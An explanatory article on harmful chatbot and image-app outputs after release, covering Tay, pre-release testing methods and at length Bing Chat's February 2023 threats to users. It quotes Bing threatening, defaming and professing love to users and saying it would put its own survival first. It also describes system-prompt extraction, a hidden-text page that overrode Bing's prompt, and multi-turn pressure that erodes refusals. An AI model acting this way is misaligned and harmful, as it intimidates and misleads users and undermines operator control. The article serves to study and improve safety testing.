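# Harmful outputs from chatbots and image apps after public release

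## How chatbots and image generators are tested before release

Chatbots are programs that answer messages in ordinary language. Image generators create or edit pictures from written instructions. Some of these products have threatened their users, sent sexual messages to children or undressed real people in photographs, often within days of a launch or an update. Researchers use the term "incident" for a report that an AI system in public use caused harm or nearly did. The best documented incidents range from Tay, a 2016 Microsoft chatbot, to image editing in Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI (since renamed SpaceXAI). Release testing is the set of checks that developers run on their products before the public can use them.

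### Tay

Microsoft launched Tay on Twitter on 23 March 2016 and withdrew it 16 hours later. The company's research arm and its Bing search unit had built it as an experiment, as Vanian reported in *Microsoft Says It’s Deeply Sorry For Its Offensive Chat Bot* (2016). Tay wrote like a 19-year-old American woman, answered other Twitter users and learned from the exchanges. It posted more than 96,000 tweets, some of them racist or sexist. Users had found that Tay would repeat text on request, which accounts for many of the worst posts but not all. When someone asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay replied that it was made up.

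A Microsoft spokesperson blamed a coordinated effort by some users to abuse Tay's commenting skills, according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*. On 25 March Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, apologised in a blog post, *Learning from Tay's introduction*. He wrote that the team had built in filters, run user studies with diverse groups and stress-tested Tay under various conditions. He said the team had prepared for many types of abuse but had made a "critical oversight" about the specific attack that came, though he did not say what the weakness was.

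Microsoft also had a reassuring precedent in Xiaoice, its similar chatbot in China, which had held more than 40 million conversations since late 2014, apparently without a major incident. But the preparations probably lacked a crowd of users trying to provoke the chatbot together. Volunteers in a user study have little reason to do this, whereas strangers on Twitter could see which attempts worked and copy them within minutes.

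### From web text to a public product

Unlike Tay, which picked up language from its users while in use, today's chatbots do most of their learning before release. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the work of more than 100 independent experts, describes the stages. Developers first collect text and pictures from across the internet and filter out duplicates and some of the harmful material. They then use this collection to train a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a vast set of adjustable numbers called weights. At this stage a language model learns to predict how a text continues, so it can continue almost any kind of writing in the collection, including abuse and erotica.

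Cleaning a chatbot's training data helps only partly. *Anticipating Safety Issues in E2E Conversational AI* (Dinan, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2021) reviews earlier experiments in which chatbots trained on clean data still gave replies that readers could take as flirtatious, and sometimes answered abuse with aggression.

The next stage is fine-tuning, which trains the model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples or ratings. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the process for ChatGPT. The model first learns to imitate ideal replies written by people or existing models. It then writes its own replies to a prompt, a set of reward signals scores them, and the training makes high-scoring replies more likely and low-scoring ones less likely. The signals cover whether a reply is correct, helpful and safe, and whether users like it. The weight given to each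 signal shapes the model's final behaviour.

Fine-tuning changes how likely a model is to produce an output, so it makes threats and sexual messages rare but not impossible. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) cites theoretical and experimental work for the claim that if a language model has any chance of producing an output, some long enough prompt will elicit it.

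A fine-tuned model is one component of the system that people use. ChatGPT, for example, is a system that adds a chat window, web access and content filters to several models, including GPT-5. The operator usually adds a system prompt, which is a set of hidden instructions placed before the user's messages. It may also add tools, such as an image generator or web search, and safety filters, which are separate programs that block requests or outputs they class as harmful. A search-integrated chatbot fetches web pages and uses them in its replies, so text that no tester has seen can influence what it writes. The system prompt, the fetched pages and the conversation so far must all fit in the context window, the text a model can take into account when it writes its next reply. Each turn of a conversation consists of one user message and the chatbot's reply.

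These additions considerably affect what a test measures. For its *System Card* (2026) on the model Claude Fable 5.1, Anthropic ran the same tests on the model alone and with its consumer chatbot's system prompt. The figures give the share of replies or conversations that the graders found acceptable.

| Test of Claude Fable 5.1 | Model alone | With system prompt |
|---|---|---|
| Single harmful requests, all subjects | 94.67% | 99.53% |
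| Single risky requests about suicide and self-harm | 99.30% | 100% |
| Simulated conversations on child safety | 84% (± 6) | 100% |
| Simulated conversations on suicide and self-harm | 60% (± 14) | 94% (± 7) |

Anthropic ran these tests without the additional safeguards in its finished product, so the table probably understates that product's protection. For the same reason, another company that builds a chatbot on the same model but writes a careless system prompt may get results closer to those in the left-hand column. Anthropic urges such companies to put safety instructions in their prompts.

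Developers often launch a product in stages. They may try a new version on a few users first, or give different groups different access. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) presents one underlying model under two names: Fable, which has strong safeguards on biology and cybersecurity and is open to everyone, and Mythos, which organisations must apply to use. Developers also update products after release. In the first year after OpenAI put GPT-4o into ChatGPT, the company released five major updates to the model's personality and helpfulness. Each involved new fine-tuning, so each was another occasion for release testing.

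### How a diffusion model makes or edits a picture

Many image generators are diffusion models, which turn random noise into a picture step by step, guided by text or another image. To train one, developers add a known amount of noise to a captioned picture and have a neural network estimate that noise from the noisy picture and the caption. They repeat this with millions of pictures and at all noise levels, from barely visible to pure noise.

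To make a new picture, the program starts from random noise. The network estimates the noise, the program subtracts part of it, and this repeats, often for tens of steps, until the picture is clean. To make the picture follow the user's text, programs commonly compute two estimates at each step, one with the text and one without it, and exaggerate the difference.

Editing starts from an existing picture. The program can add enough noise to wipe out the detail but keep the broad outline, then remove the noise while following a new instruction. It can also redo one marked region and leave the rest of the picture unchanged.

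The generator fills the region using patterns from its training pictures. A program that "removes" someone's clothes has no information about the body underneath, so it adds a plausible body to a recognisable person. The result is a non-consensual synthetic intimate image, an AI-made sexualised picture of a real person who did not agree to it. The same process can sexualise a picture even when the instruction isn't sexual, if the training pictures tend to be sexualised. Some newer generators build a picture piece by piece, much as a language model builds a sentence, but they also fill gaps using their training data.

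### What the usual tests can observe

The least expensive test is a benchmark, a fixed set of prompts. The developer gives them to each new version, and people or another model grade the replies. Because the prompts stay the same, benchmarks are good for comparing one version with the next. Anthropic's set of harmful requests covers 16 policy areas and seven languages. A matching set of legitimate questions on sensitive subjects tests whether the model refuses too often.

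Pre-release tests are weak at anticipating what people will do with a product. *Reality Check* (Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2025) points out that most benchmarks for generative AI treat each question and reply as an independent pair, and may miss failures that surface only in deployment or over a longer time. Benchmarks also measure only harms that somebody has already defined. Users can phrase the same request in practically unlimited ways, and the same words can draw different replies, so *Multi-Level Testing of Conversational AI Systems* (Masserini, 2026) argues for grading chatbots by probabilities instead of pass or fail.

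Simulated conversations partly address the first complaint. At Anthropic, policy experts describe an imaginary user's character, aims and tactics, and a second Claude model plays that user over many turns. In the table above, the bare model handled 99.30% of single requests about suicide and self-harm acceptably, but only 60% of conversations. Some of that gap may come from the grading, since a conversation passes only if the model behaves appropriately throughout. Still, a developer who tested only single requests would have seen almost nothing wrong. The imaginary users do only what the experts thought of, a limit that tests built from real conversations are meant to avoid.

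In red teaming, people or programs try to make a system produce harmful output. Microsoft set up its AI Red Team in 2018, two years after Tay and five years before Bing Chat, and by October 2024 the team had tested more than 100 products. Red teamers can attack the whole product, including its filters and search, and follow up on anything odd they notice, so they can find types of harm that no set of test questions covers yet.

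Bullwinkel and colleagues write that when a prompt draws out something harmful, the testing team may not know how likely that prompt or a similar one is to do so again, or why it worked. Automated tools help estimate how often a prompt produces harmful output by running it many times.

Red teamers can overlook ordinary users. Most safety research assumes a user who is trying to break the system and neglects one who encounters harmful output by accident. The Microsoft team thinks the accidental case is probably worse, even when the output is identical. Feffer and Sinha (2024) surveyed red teaming in *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* and judged that presenting it as a cure for every risk comes close to "security theater". Checks of this kind can reveal particular errors, as Dinan and colleagues said of their own test tools, but can never prove that there are none.

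Small trials test a model with users who follow no script. OpenAI gives a candidate version to a small number of ChatGPT users and looks at thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and patterns of use. Because these measures are aggregates, one frightening reply among a hundred thousand ordinary ones will hardly change them, and a habit of the model's that users enjoy will raise them even if it harms those users. OpenAI's own experts also chat informally with each new model before launch, in what the company calls "vibe checks", and can notice changes in tone that no metric measures.

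Schwartz and colleagues propose field tests in which hundreds or thousands of volunteers use a system over days or weeks while researchers record how their behaviour changes. These tests would come closer to ordinary use than the methods described so far, but they are slow and expensive, and their use on AI systems is still fairly new. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", meaning that results before release do not reliably predict how useful or risky a system will be once people are using it.

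When testing reveals a problem, the developer still has to decide what to do about it. In May 2025 OpenAI said that the safety tests that could stop a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by a malicious user. It also tested answers to questions about suicide and health, but it used its measures of other misbehaviour, such as deception, more to track progress than to delay a release.

### Who asked for the output

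Harm can start with or without a malicious user. A system can produce harmful output that nobody requested, or output that harms the user who requested it. A user can also request output that harms someone else.

Dinan and colleagues had proposed a different classification, based on what the chatbot does. It may start the harm itself (they named this the "Tay effect"), agree with a user's hateful remark, or give dangerous advice in an emergency. This classification leaves out who asked for the output and whom it harmed. Users asked for many of Tay's worst tweets, and the people insulted were mostly not the ones who had asked. Tay's reply about the Holocaust was different, because the question did not call for a denial. The same product can evidently do harm in more than one way, so who asked has to be determined separately for each output.

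Chatbots and image apps sometimes produce harmful outputs in response to harmless requests. Bing Chat threatened users in February 2023, and the Lensa app produced nude or sexualised images for users who had asked only for a portrait. Tests that count refusals are of little use for finding such outputs, because there is no harmful request to refuse. Testers have to send harmless requests many times and check the results. Microsoft's red team tested an image generator this way. It asked for scenes such as a secretary talking to a boss, without stating anyone's gender, ran each request 50 times and labelled the people in the pictures by hand.

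Harm to the person who asked is harder to recognise from the words alone. Sexual role-play may be acceptable when an adult has chosen it, but not when the same text is sent to a 13-year-old. Whether a reply is harmful depends largely on the user's age and state of mind, which the system may have no information about, and on the direction of the conversation. For this reason, Microsoft's testers have played bereaved users and users with thoughts of self-harm over many turns. User ratings can be badly misleading, because the user wanted the reply and may well give it a thumbs-up.

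When an output harms someone other than the user, the victim is not part of the test. Microsoft's red team examined one such case, in which a scammer uses a language model to talk people out of their money. Grok's edits of real people's photographs are the main example among the later cases. A user who requests such an edit gets what they wanted, so a user trial would record a success. The woman in the photograph cannot give feedback and may not know that the picture exists. A safety filter can examine the request and the image, but it cannot determine from them whether she consented. Unless the developer decides beforehand to refuse such edits of real people, no score from the tests described here will reveal the problem.

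## Bing Chat's threats to users in February 2023

In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot, Bing Chat, to its Bing search engine. Within ten days the chatbot had told a student that its rules mattered more than not harming him, told a philosophy professor that it could ruin him, and claimed to have evidence linking a reporter to a murder. Because Bing Chat could search the web, it could find what people had written about it, and some of its threats were responses to those pages.

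### A trial in India, then a public preview

Microsoft had been testing a chat feature for Bing, code-named Sydney, since late 2020, starting in India with earlier language models, a spokesperson confirmed after the threats made the news. *‘You are irrelevant and doomed’* (Mollman, 2023) described a complaint that apparently came from those tests. On 23 November 2022, Deepa Gupta, a user in India, wrote on Microsoft's support forum that Sydney had become rude after a comparison with a robot called Sofia. When Gupta warned the chatbot about reporting it, it replied that nobody would listen or help and that Gupta was "irrelevant and doomed". When Gupta mentioned sharing screenshots, it called the idea futile and Gupta "either delusional or paranoid".

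By then Microsoft had newer models from its partner OpenAI. Jordi Ribas, the Microsoft vice president responsible for Bing, explained the long wait in an interview with the Associated Press (AP), whose story NBC DFW published as *Bing's AI Chatbot Has Insulted People's Looks and Compared Them to Hitler*. Microsoft had received GPT-3.5 more than a year earlier, but the model made too many factual errors for a search engine. Ribas thought it still fell short in November 2022, when OpenAI built ChatGPT on the same technology. Microsoft also wanted time to connect the model to current search results. Ribas spoke before the threats became news, and he did not give rudeness to users as a reason for holding the product back.

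Microsoft opened the new Bing on 7 February 2023 as a limited preview with a waitlist, and planned to let in millions of people within weeks. It wrote that it needed real-world feedback to improve its models (Microsoft, 2023), so members of the public were part of the testing from the first day. The chatbot ran on an early version of GPT-4, which OpenAI had not yet released.

### The leaked system prompt

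On 8 February, Kevin Liu, a student at Stanford University, got the chatbot to print its system prompt. TIME's *The New AI-Powered Bing Is Threatening Users. That’s No Laughing Matter* recounts that Marvin von Hagen, a 23-year-old student in Germany, did the same a day later and posted a screenshot on Twitter. The prompt described the model as the chat mode of Bing search and included instructions to identify itself as Bing and not to disclose its internal name, Sydney. The chatbot described that name to von Hagen as "confidential and permanent".

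A language model can easily make up a plausible list of rules, so some people doubted that the text was real. Commenters argued about it under *Bing Chat is blatantly, aggressively misaligned*, a post on the web forum LessWrong. One of them had extracted the text many times and had seen it change when Microsoft updated Bing, which is hard to explain if the model was reciting something memorised in training. Better evidence is that Microsoft spokesperson Caitlin Roulston told The Verge on 14 February that the rules were genuine and belonged to "an evolving list of controls". Sydney was the name of an earlier chat experiment. Microsoft was phasing the name out, but it still turned up occasionally.

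The leaked rules contained nothing dangerous. But the students' posts and the news stories about them linked named people to the leak, and Bing could search the web for those names.

### How search shaped the threats to von Hagen

Five days after posting the rules, von Hagen asked Bing about himself. BGR's *ChatGPT in Microsoft Bing threatens user* and Tech Newsday's *Bing chatbot threatens user* give the order of the questions and answers. These articles and the way such a product works suggest the following sequence.

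1. Von Hagen introduced himself and asked what Bing knew about him and what its honest opinion of him was. Nothing in the question was hostile.
2. Bing searched the web for him. It found his course in Munich, his internship at the carmaker Tesla, his birthday and the date he had joined Twitter. It also found his posts about its rules.
3. The program put text from these pages into the context window, alongside the system prompt and von Hagen's question. The context window now held an instruction to keep a name confidential, evidence that somebody had published it, and a question from a user with the same name as that person.
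4. The model wrote a reply to fit all this text. It called von Hagen talented and curious, but also a potential threat to its "integrity and confidentiality".
5. Von Hagen asked whether protecting its rules was more important to it than not harming him. Its own accusation was by now part of the context window too, and it answered: "My rules are more important than not harming you".

Bing's replies strongly suggest that it found the posts by searching. Tangermann, in *Microsoft’s Bing AI Now Threatening Users Who Provoke It*, quoted a version in which the chatbot accused von Hagen of hacking it and posting "some of my secrets on Twitter". Those posts were only days old, so the model could not have learned of them in training. In that version Bing also called him a threat to its "security and privacy", which differs from the wording in TIME, so von Hagen probably asked the question more than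 once and got a hostile answer each time.

Von Hagen also asked Bing whether his survival or the chatbot's was more important, and it replied that it would probably choose its own. This reply is weaker evidence of a fault than the first accusation, because the question offered only two answers and invited a dramatic one. Before the first accusation, von Hagen had asked only for an opinion.

Web search explains the subject of the threats but not their tone, since a model could have mentioned the same posts politely or left them out. The system prompt may have contributed to the tone because it presented the name Sydney as a secret, which in effect made von Hagen the person who had revealed it.

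Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter Stratechery, tried to reproduce several of the strange conversations by typing in the same prompts. This failed, but he got similar behaviour by following up on von Hagen's tweet about the threats. Thompson also thought that Microsoft might have changed the product in the meantime, so his experience is only suggestive. It fits a feedback loop in which people publish Bing's odd replies, Bing retrieves the reports, and these prompt more odd replies. A conversation published in Futurism followed the same pattern. When the subject was a journalist's coverage of Bing's faults, Bing called the journalist "the culprit and the enemy" and a liar.

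In March 2023, Microsoft introduced tags that helped the model distinguish between the user's messages, the search results and its own earlier replies, according to gHacks' *Microsoft pumps Bing Chat sessions to 8 turns*. A model that confuses these could easily treat a news story about its behaviour as part of the conversation, or as a description of how it ought to behave. The tags did not fully prevent such confusion. One user, Cristiano Giardina, built a web page with hidden text that overrode the system prompt and brought back the Sydney persona once Bing had read it.

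### Lazar, O'Brien and Roose

Bing Chat told Seth Lazar, a philosophy professor, "I can hack you, I can expose you, I can ruin you", and also mentioned blackmail. The messages then disappeared from the window, but Lazar had recorded his screen and posted the recording on Twitter.

The AP also saw Bing write a toxic answer, erase it within seconds, and offer a fun fact about a breakfast cereal mascot. The most likely explanation is a safety filter that checked each reply as it appeared on the screen. If so, the filter correctly flagged the messages, but too late to keep the user from reading them. It may also have made the problem look smaller than it was, because users without a recording had no proof of what Bing had written.

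Matt O'Brien, the AP reporter, had earlier written about Bing's factual mistakes. In a long conversation on 15 February, the chatbot complained about that coverage, denied the mistakes and threatened to expose him for spreading falsehoods. When he asked it to explain itself, it became more hostile, insulting his height, face and teeth, comparing him to Hitler, Pol Pot and Stalin, and claiming to have evidence tying him to a murder in the 1990s. As with von Hagen, the hostility centred on what the user had published about Bing.

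The next day, when Microsoft had not answered the AP's questions, the chatbot gave a reply. It wrote that it did not recall speaking to the AP or comparing anyone to Hitler, and that this sounded unlikely. The reply is no evidence of whether the conversation took place, because a new session started with an empty context window and the model had no access to the earlier conversation unless a search found a report of it.

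Other outputs were more bizarre than threatening. In a conversation with a journalist from The Verge, Bing claimed without evidence that it had spied on Microsoft's employees through their webcams.

Kevin Roose, a technology columnist at the *New York Times*, had the conversation that drew the most attention. Over two hours, the chatbot told him that its real name was Sydney, that it wanted to escape from the search engine, and that it loved him. It insisted that he was not happily married and should be with it instead. The newspaper put the story on its front page. The effects may have outlasted the product. Roose later wrote that other companies' language models treated him as a threat because of this reporting. If he is right, his articles reached those models through their training data, a slower process than the web search that gave Bing Chat information about von Hagen within days.

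Unlike von Hagen's conversation, Roose's was very long, and Bing Chat's declarations of love had little to do with anything on the web. Microsoft emphasised the conversation's length as the cause.

### Microsoft's explanation and the limits on conversations

Microsoft gave its account in a blog post on 15 February, *The new Bing & Edge – Learning from our first week*. It wrote that in sessions of 15 or more questions, Bing could become repetitive, or users could provoke it into replies that were unhelpful or did not fit its "designed tone". Microsoft suggested that a very long session could confuse the model about which question it was answering, and that the model sometimes took on the tone of the user's messages. The company thought this took a lot of prompting and that most people would never see it. It also reported that 71% of user ratings of Bing's AI-written answers were a thumbs up.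 Most of those answers were to ordinary searches, so the figure is of little use for judging the threats.

Two days later, Microsoft announced a cap on chats of 5 turns per session and 50 turns per day in *The new Bing & Edge – Updates to Chat*. After the fifth turn, the user had to start a new topic, and Bing cleared the context window. Microsoft wrote that the vast majority of users found their answers within 5 turns and that only about 1% of conversations had 50 or more messages.

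The 1% of conversations with 50 messages probably understates how many people were exposed to the problem. Microsoft had said the trouble arose at 15 questions, and conversations of that length must have been at least as common as those with 50 messages, and were probably more common. A month after the launch, Microsoft's *The new Bing and Edge – Progress from First Month* put the preview at more than a million users. If each of them had held just one conversation, 1% would be more than 10,000 conversations.

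Microsoft's explanation, that long conversations led to the hostility, fits some of the known cases poorly. It fits Roose's two-hour conversation well, and O'Brien's was long too. But the AP found that Bing turned defensive after a handful of questions about its mistakes, and Bing made its first accusation against von Hagen almost at once. A cap of 5 turns would have cut Roose's conversation short but probably left von Hagen's much as it was. Microsoft did not mention search results as a source of hostility in either post, and in the first it said it planned to send the model four times as much search data for questions about facts and figures.

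Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, objected to the word "tone". He told the AP that the problem was far more serious, because the chatbot sometimes defamed people and could leave users deeply disturbed. He also said that Microsoft had removed the guardrails OpenAI built into ChatGPT, which he called "utterly bizarre". ChatGPT was much less likely to insult people, but it is less certain that Microsoft removed anything, because Bing ran on a different model that may never have had the same fine-tuning.

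Microsoft also changed the chatbot's system prompt, instructing it to end a conversation when it disagreed with the user and not to discuss its own existence. When users asked about its feelings or about Sydney, Bing now replied that it preferred not to continue the conversation. These changes came at about the same time as the caps, so nobody outside the company can easily tell how much of the improvement was due to shorter sessions.

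Many users disliked the result. Some called the chatbot useless, and a few believed that Sydney had been conscious and that Microsoft had "lobotomized" it. Microsoft raised the caps four days after imposing them. In the post announcing that increase, *The new Bing and Edge*, it acknowledged that many people wanted longer chats back so that they could search more effectively. Microsoft then kept raising the caps, as reported in Digital Trends' *Microsoft tests the daily turn limit of Bing Chat once again* (2023) and Tech Newsday's *Microsoft increases Bing Chat’s session limit* (2023).

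| Date in 2023 | Turns per session | Turns per day |
|---|---|---|
| 17 February | 5 | 50 |
| 21 February | 6 | 60 |
| 24 February | 6 | 100 |
| Early March | 8 | 100 |
| 8 March | 10 | 120 |
| End of March | 20 | 200 |

Microsoft had raised the session cap above 15 questions, the length at which it first saw trouble, by the end of March, and eventually raised it to 30. The company evidently trusted its other changes, such as the tags on search results and the new instructions, to keep long conversations in order. The threats did not slow the product's expansion much. On 22 February, five days after introducing the caps, Microsoft was bringing the chatbot to smartphones, according to *Microsoft to launch Bing chatbot on smartphones after curbing its wayward A.I.* by O'Brien (2023), a reporter whom the chatbot had compared to Hitler a week earlier.

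### What the companies knew before the launch

Microsoft's executives said that only public use could have revealed these faults. Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, told Roose that they were "impossible to discover in the lab". Yusuf Mehdi, the vice president for consumer marketing, said that nobody can build the perfect product in a lab. NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights' *Turmoil at OpenAI Points to Dangers of Testing Generative Artificial Intelligence* quotes his remark as typical of an industry that tests its products on consumers. Microsoft (2023) kept to this position in May, writing that learning from the preview had been critical to Bing's success.

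Gupta's complaint is the main evidence against them. Fortune, which published Mollman's article, could not confirm that the replies were authentic, and Microsoft declined to comment on them. But the date makes a hoax unlikely. Willison points out in *Notes from Bing Chat* that the complaint appeared a week before ChatGPT came out. It used the name Sydney more than two months before the students published that name, and the replies closely resemble those that Roose and others received in February. Anyone faking the complaint would have had to know the secret name and guess fairly accurately how the chatbot would later misbehave. Gary Marcus, an AI researcher and frequent critic of the industry, first thought the post was a hoax but later concluded that it was real.

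There is good evidence that a user told Microsoft about this behaviour eleven weeks before the launch, but no public evidence that the complaint reached the Bing team or the people who decided on the launch. Ben Schmidt of the data-mapping company Nomic, who drew attention to the post, noted that the Microsoft representative who answered Gupta had no idea what was going on. Roulston said that lessons from the Indian tests had informed the new Bing, but did not say which ones. The AP found it unclear how much Microsoft had known about the aggression.

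Scott's remark could be literally true, since Gupta was a user, not a lab tester. But the problem had apparently come up in a small trial long before the chatbot was released much more widely. A company that relies on users to find faults needs a way to get their complaints to its developers, which seems to have been missing in Gupta's case.

The Wall Street Journal, citing unnamed people, reported in 2023 that OpenAI had also warned Microsoft early that year against rushing to integrate OpenAI's technology without training it further. Commenters on LessWrong quoted the passage as a sign that the companies had disagreed. Even if the report is accurate, it is unclear whether OpenAI expected threats to users or was thinking mainly of wrong answers.

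A separate dispute concerns whether the Deployment Safety Board, which Microsoft and OpenAI ran jointly, reviewed GPT-4 before the Indian test. In a policy document, Microsoft wrote that the companies had set up the board's procedures in 2021 to review powerful models before their first release, and that they had used these procedures for GPT-4. But Rosie Campbell, a former OpenAI employee, testified in 2026 in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI that Microsoft had deployed a version of GPT-4 in India through Bing before the board had evaluated it, according to TechCrunch's *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope*.

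Other people from OpenAI have given similar accounts. In December 2022, an employee reportedly took aside Tasha McCauley, then an OpenAI board member, and asked whether she knew about "the breach" in India. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had not mentioned it during many hours of briefings. Jacob Hilton, then an OpenAI researcher, recalled that the missing review was "kind of completely ignored".

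These accounts agree that the test went ahead before the required review, though they come largely from people who had left OpenAI or fallen out with its leadership. The jury never weighed this evidence, because it decided that Musk had filed his suit too late, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Microsoft's document does not necessarily contradict the former staff, since the board could have reviewed GPT-4 between the Indian test and the February launch.

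The accounts also differ about the model. Campbell referred to a version of GPT-4, while others have described the model as an early version of ChatGPT. Roulston said only that Sydney was based on "earlier models", which may mean those used in the first tests in 2020. It is therefore unclear which model answered Gupta, though the dates are consistent with it being the unreviewed one.

A review probably would not have stopped the threats. A board looking for dangerous capabilities could well have approved a chatbot that sent hostile messages. Campbell testified that the model was not a huge risk. She wanted the companies to get used to following their safety procedures before the technology became more powerful.

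### Harm and alarm

No threat from Bing Chat is known to have led to action, and the chatbot had no obvious means of carrying one out. It could search the web and write replies. Microsoft listed sending email among the features users were still asking for in its post of 15 February. The personal details the chatbot recited to von Hagen were already public, and he told TIME that he did not feel personally at risk because the tool could do so little.

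There is good evidence that Bing Chat wrote the threats, though most of it comes from the people who received them. The AP had its own conversation with the chatbot, Lazar had a recording, and von Hagen published screenshots. The AI Incident Database, a public collection of such reports, cautiously titled its entry *Bing AI Search Tool Reportedly Declared Threats against Users* (2023). Microsoft never denied the conversations and conceded in general terms that Bing's style had gone wrong.

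The documented harm consists of insults, false accusations and some distress. The most serious accusation was the murder claim against O'Brien. Bing made it to O'Brien himself, and the AP published it as an example of a malfunction, so it probably did little damage to his reputation. It could have done much more if Bing had sent it to a stranger who had asked about him. GBH's *Microsoft's new AI chatbot has been saying some crazy and unhinged things* (2023) reports that O'Brien was floored by the hostility even though he knew the program had no feelings. Roose said he was deeply unsettled.

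The users Bing Chat threatened had some protection. The early users included reporters, analysts and influencers whom Microsoft had invited, as Small notes in *Bing's New Chatbot Has Threatened, Gaslit, and Flirted with Users*. Several were deliberately testing the chatbot's limits, and they had an audience that would take their side. An isolated or suicidal person might have reacted quite differently to the message telling Gupta that nobody would care or help. There is no record of Bing Chat harming such a person in this period, but someone in that state would also have been less likely to report harm.

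Much of the alarm in February was about future systems. Connor Leahy, the head of the AI safety company Conjecture, called Sydney "a warning shot" and expected systems of its type to become a threat to humanity's existence. Von Hagen said he was scared "in the long term" of an AI that could actually harm him. In July 2023 the computer scientist Stuart Russell cited Roose's conversation when he argued for stricter regulation before the US Senate.

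## Why chatbots drift into hostile behaviour in long conversations

A chatbot that at first refuses a harmful request will often comply once the user has pressed it for a while. Salmani and Lewis (2026), in *Evaluating Language Model Safety Across Long Adversarial Conversations*, measured this in three publicly downloadable models made by OpenAI, Meta and Google. Each conversation opened with a harmful request for either specialised medical advice or information about building weapons. A second copy of the same model then played a user who kept pressing for an answer. A separate program, Llama Guard 4, classed each reply as safe or unsafe.

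For short conversations, the model and the simulated user each wrote two alternative messages at every step, which gave 2,048 different conversations by the sixth reply. The researchers repeated this ten times for each model and request. The number of branches doubles at every step, so for long conversations they ran 2,500 unbranched conversations per model and request, up to the 51st reply. The table gives the share of replies classed as safe.

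| Model and request | First reply | Sixth reply | 51st reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, medical | 90% | 46% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS-20B, weapons | 100% | 55% | 38% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, medical | 100% | 43% | 22% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, weapons | 100% | 61% | 44% |
| Gemma-4-26B, medical | 85% | 38% | 15% |
| Gemma-4-26B, weapons | 100% | 52% | 36% |

The safe share fell by 39 to 57 percentage points by the sixth reply, then by only another 16 to 23 points over the next 45 replies.

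Harsher requests do not fully explain the decline, because Llama Guard classed more of the simulated user's messages as safe as the conversations went on. But a mild follow-up question can still pursue a harmful aim, and hostile text earlier in a conversation may have influenced the classifier. Salmani and Lewis do not claim to have found the cause. They also measured compliance rather than hostility, and giving in to a persistent user is nearly the opposite of insulting people, as Bing Chat did.

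### Four explanations

Researchers and commentators have proposed four main reasons why a chatbot might turn hostile.

| Explanation | What it predicts | A test that would single it out |
|---|---|---|
| The model continues the tone of the text before it | Hostile replies follow hostile text, even in a short conversation | Keep the length the same and replace rude messages with polite ones |
| The system prompt loses influence | Replies drift as text accumulates, whatever its tone | Repeat the system prompt late in the conversation |
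| Fine-tuning was too light, or covered only short exchanges | Light fine-tuning makes even early replies unreliable; short exchanges leave only later ones unreliable | Fine-tune copies of one model on short and on long conversations, then compare them |
| The model writes as a character known from fiction | Drift depends on the subject, above all on questions about the chatbot's own nature | Keep length and tone the same and change the subject |

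More than one of these explanations can be true at once. When a system prompt loses influence, the model falls back on the behaviour it learned in fine-tuning, which in most current chatbots is polite. The loss of influence should therefore lead to hostility only if the fine-tuning was weak or something else in the conversation pushes the model towards hostility.

### Rude text and rude replies

*Can ChatGPT reciprocate impoliteness?* (Tantucci and Culpeper, 2026) reports the most direct test of tone-matching, which used five real arguments about parking from YouTube videos. At each step, Tantucci and Culpeper gave ChatGPT 4.0 everything the people had said so far and asked for the most plausible reply by one of them. They scored the replies by counting insulting phrases and words, adding a point for "you" and adjusting for length. On this scale, "idiot" scores 3, and a swearword in front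 of it adds a point.

ChatGPT's score rose by about one point for every 15 contributions to the argument. Late in the disputes it produced crude personal insults and a threat to scratch someone's car. The people in the videos were ruder overall, while ChatGPT relied more on sarcasm and other implied insults (27% of its replies, against 9% of theirs). The size of the rise is slightly uncertain because the manuscript gives an estimate of 0.08 points per contribution with an interval of 0.1 to 0.14, which does not contain the estimate. At least one of the numbers must be a misprint.

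Lancaster University's *AI can give as good as it gets ... or better* announced the study with the claim that AI systems "can learn to seek revenge", but the experiment supports much less than that. ChatGPT was predicting what an angry motorist would say next in an escalating row, where an accurate prediction is rude, and nobody had insulted ChatGPT itself. The study does show that the model follows the tone of a conversation closely and that its fine-tuning did not prevent insults in this setting, though a chatbot writing as itself might behave quite differently.

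Users also tend to become ruder as a conversation goes on. Zeng, Hasan and He (2026) analysed 777,453 English conversations from 2023 in *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?*, using data from sites where people try out and compare models. Insults and threats increased over a session, while attempts to override the chatbot's safeguards were concentrated in the first message. The word lists used to find insults and threats produce many false positives (only 30% of a sample of flagged insults were genuine), so the size of the increase is uncertain. People who have long conversations may also differ from those who stop early. Still, conversation length and user tone probably change together in ordinary use, and chat logs alone cannot separate their effects on the chatbot.

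### Instructions lose influence

Researchers had measured how chatbots drift away from their instructions well before the 2026 studies. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had two copies of a chatbot, each with its own system prompt, talk to each other for eight turns. One prompt was an instruction to always reply in French. To check a given turn, the researchers replaced the partner's message with a test question, such as what to do in London as a tourist. A short program then scored how well the answer followed the prompt, from 0 to 1.

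Over 200 conversations with Meta's LLaMA2-chat-70B, the scores gradually fell. GPT-3.5 drifted too. The Meta chatbot also began to follow its partner's system prompt, which it had never been given, presumably because it picked up the style of the partner's messages. That result is equally consistent with tone-matching and a fading prompt.

Li and colleagues suspected that the drift came from attention, the process by which a language model weighs all the earlier text when it chooses its next token (a word or part of a word). In a smaller Llama model, the share of attention on the system prompt stayed roughly level within a reply but dropped sharply from one turn to the next. This drop accompanied the drift but may not have caused it. The researchers also devised a way to raise attention to the system prompt, which helped the model follow the prompt, with a better trade-off against general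 performance than two alternatives.

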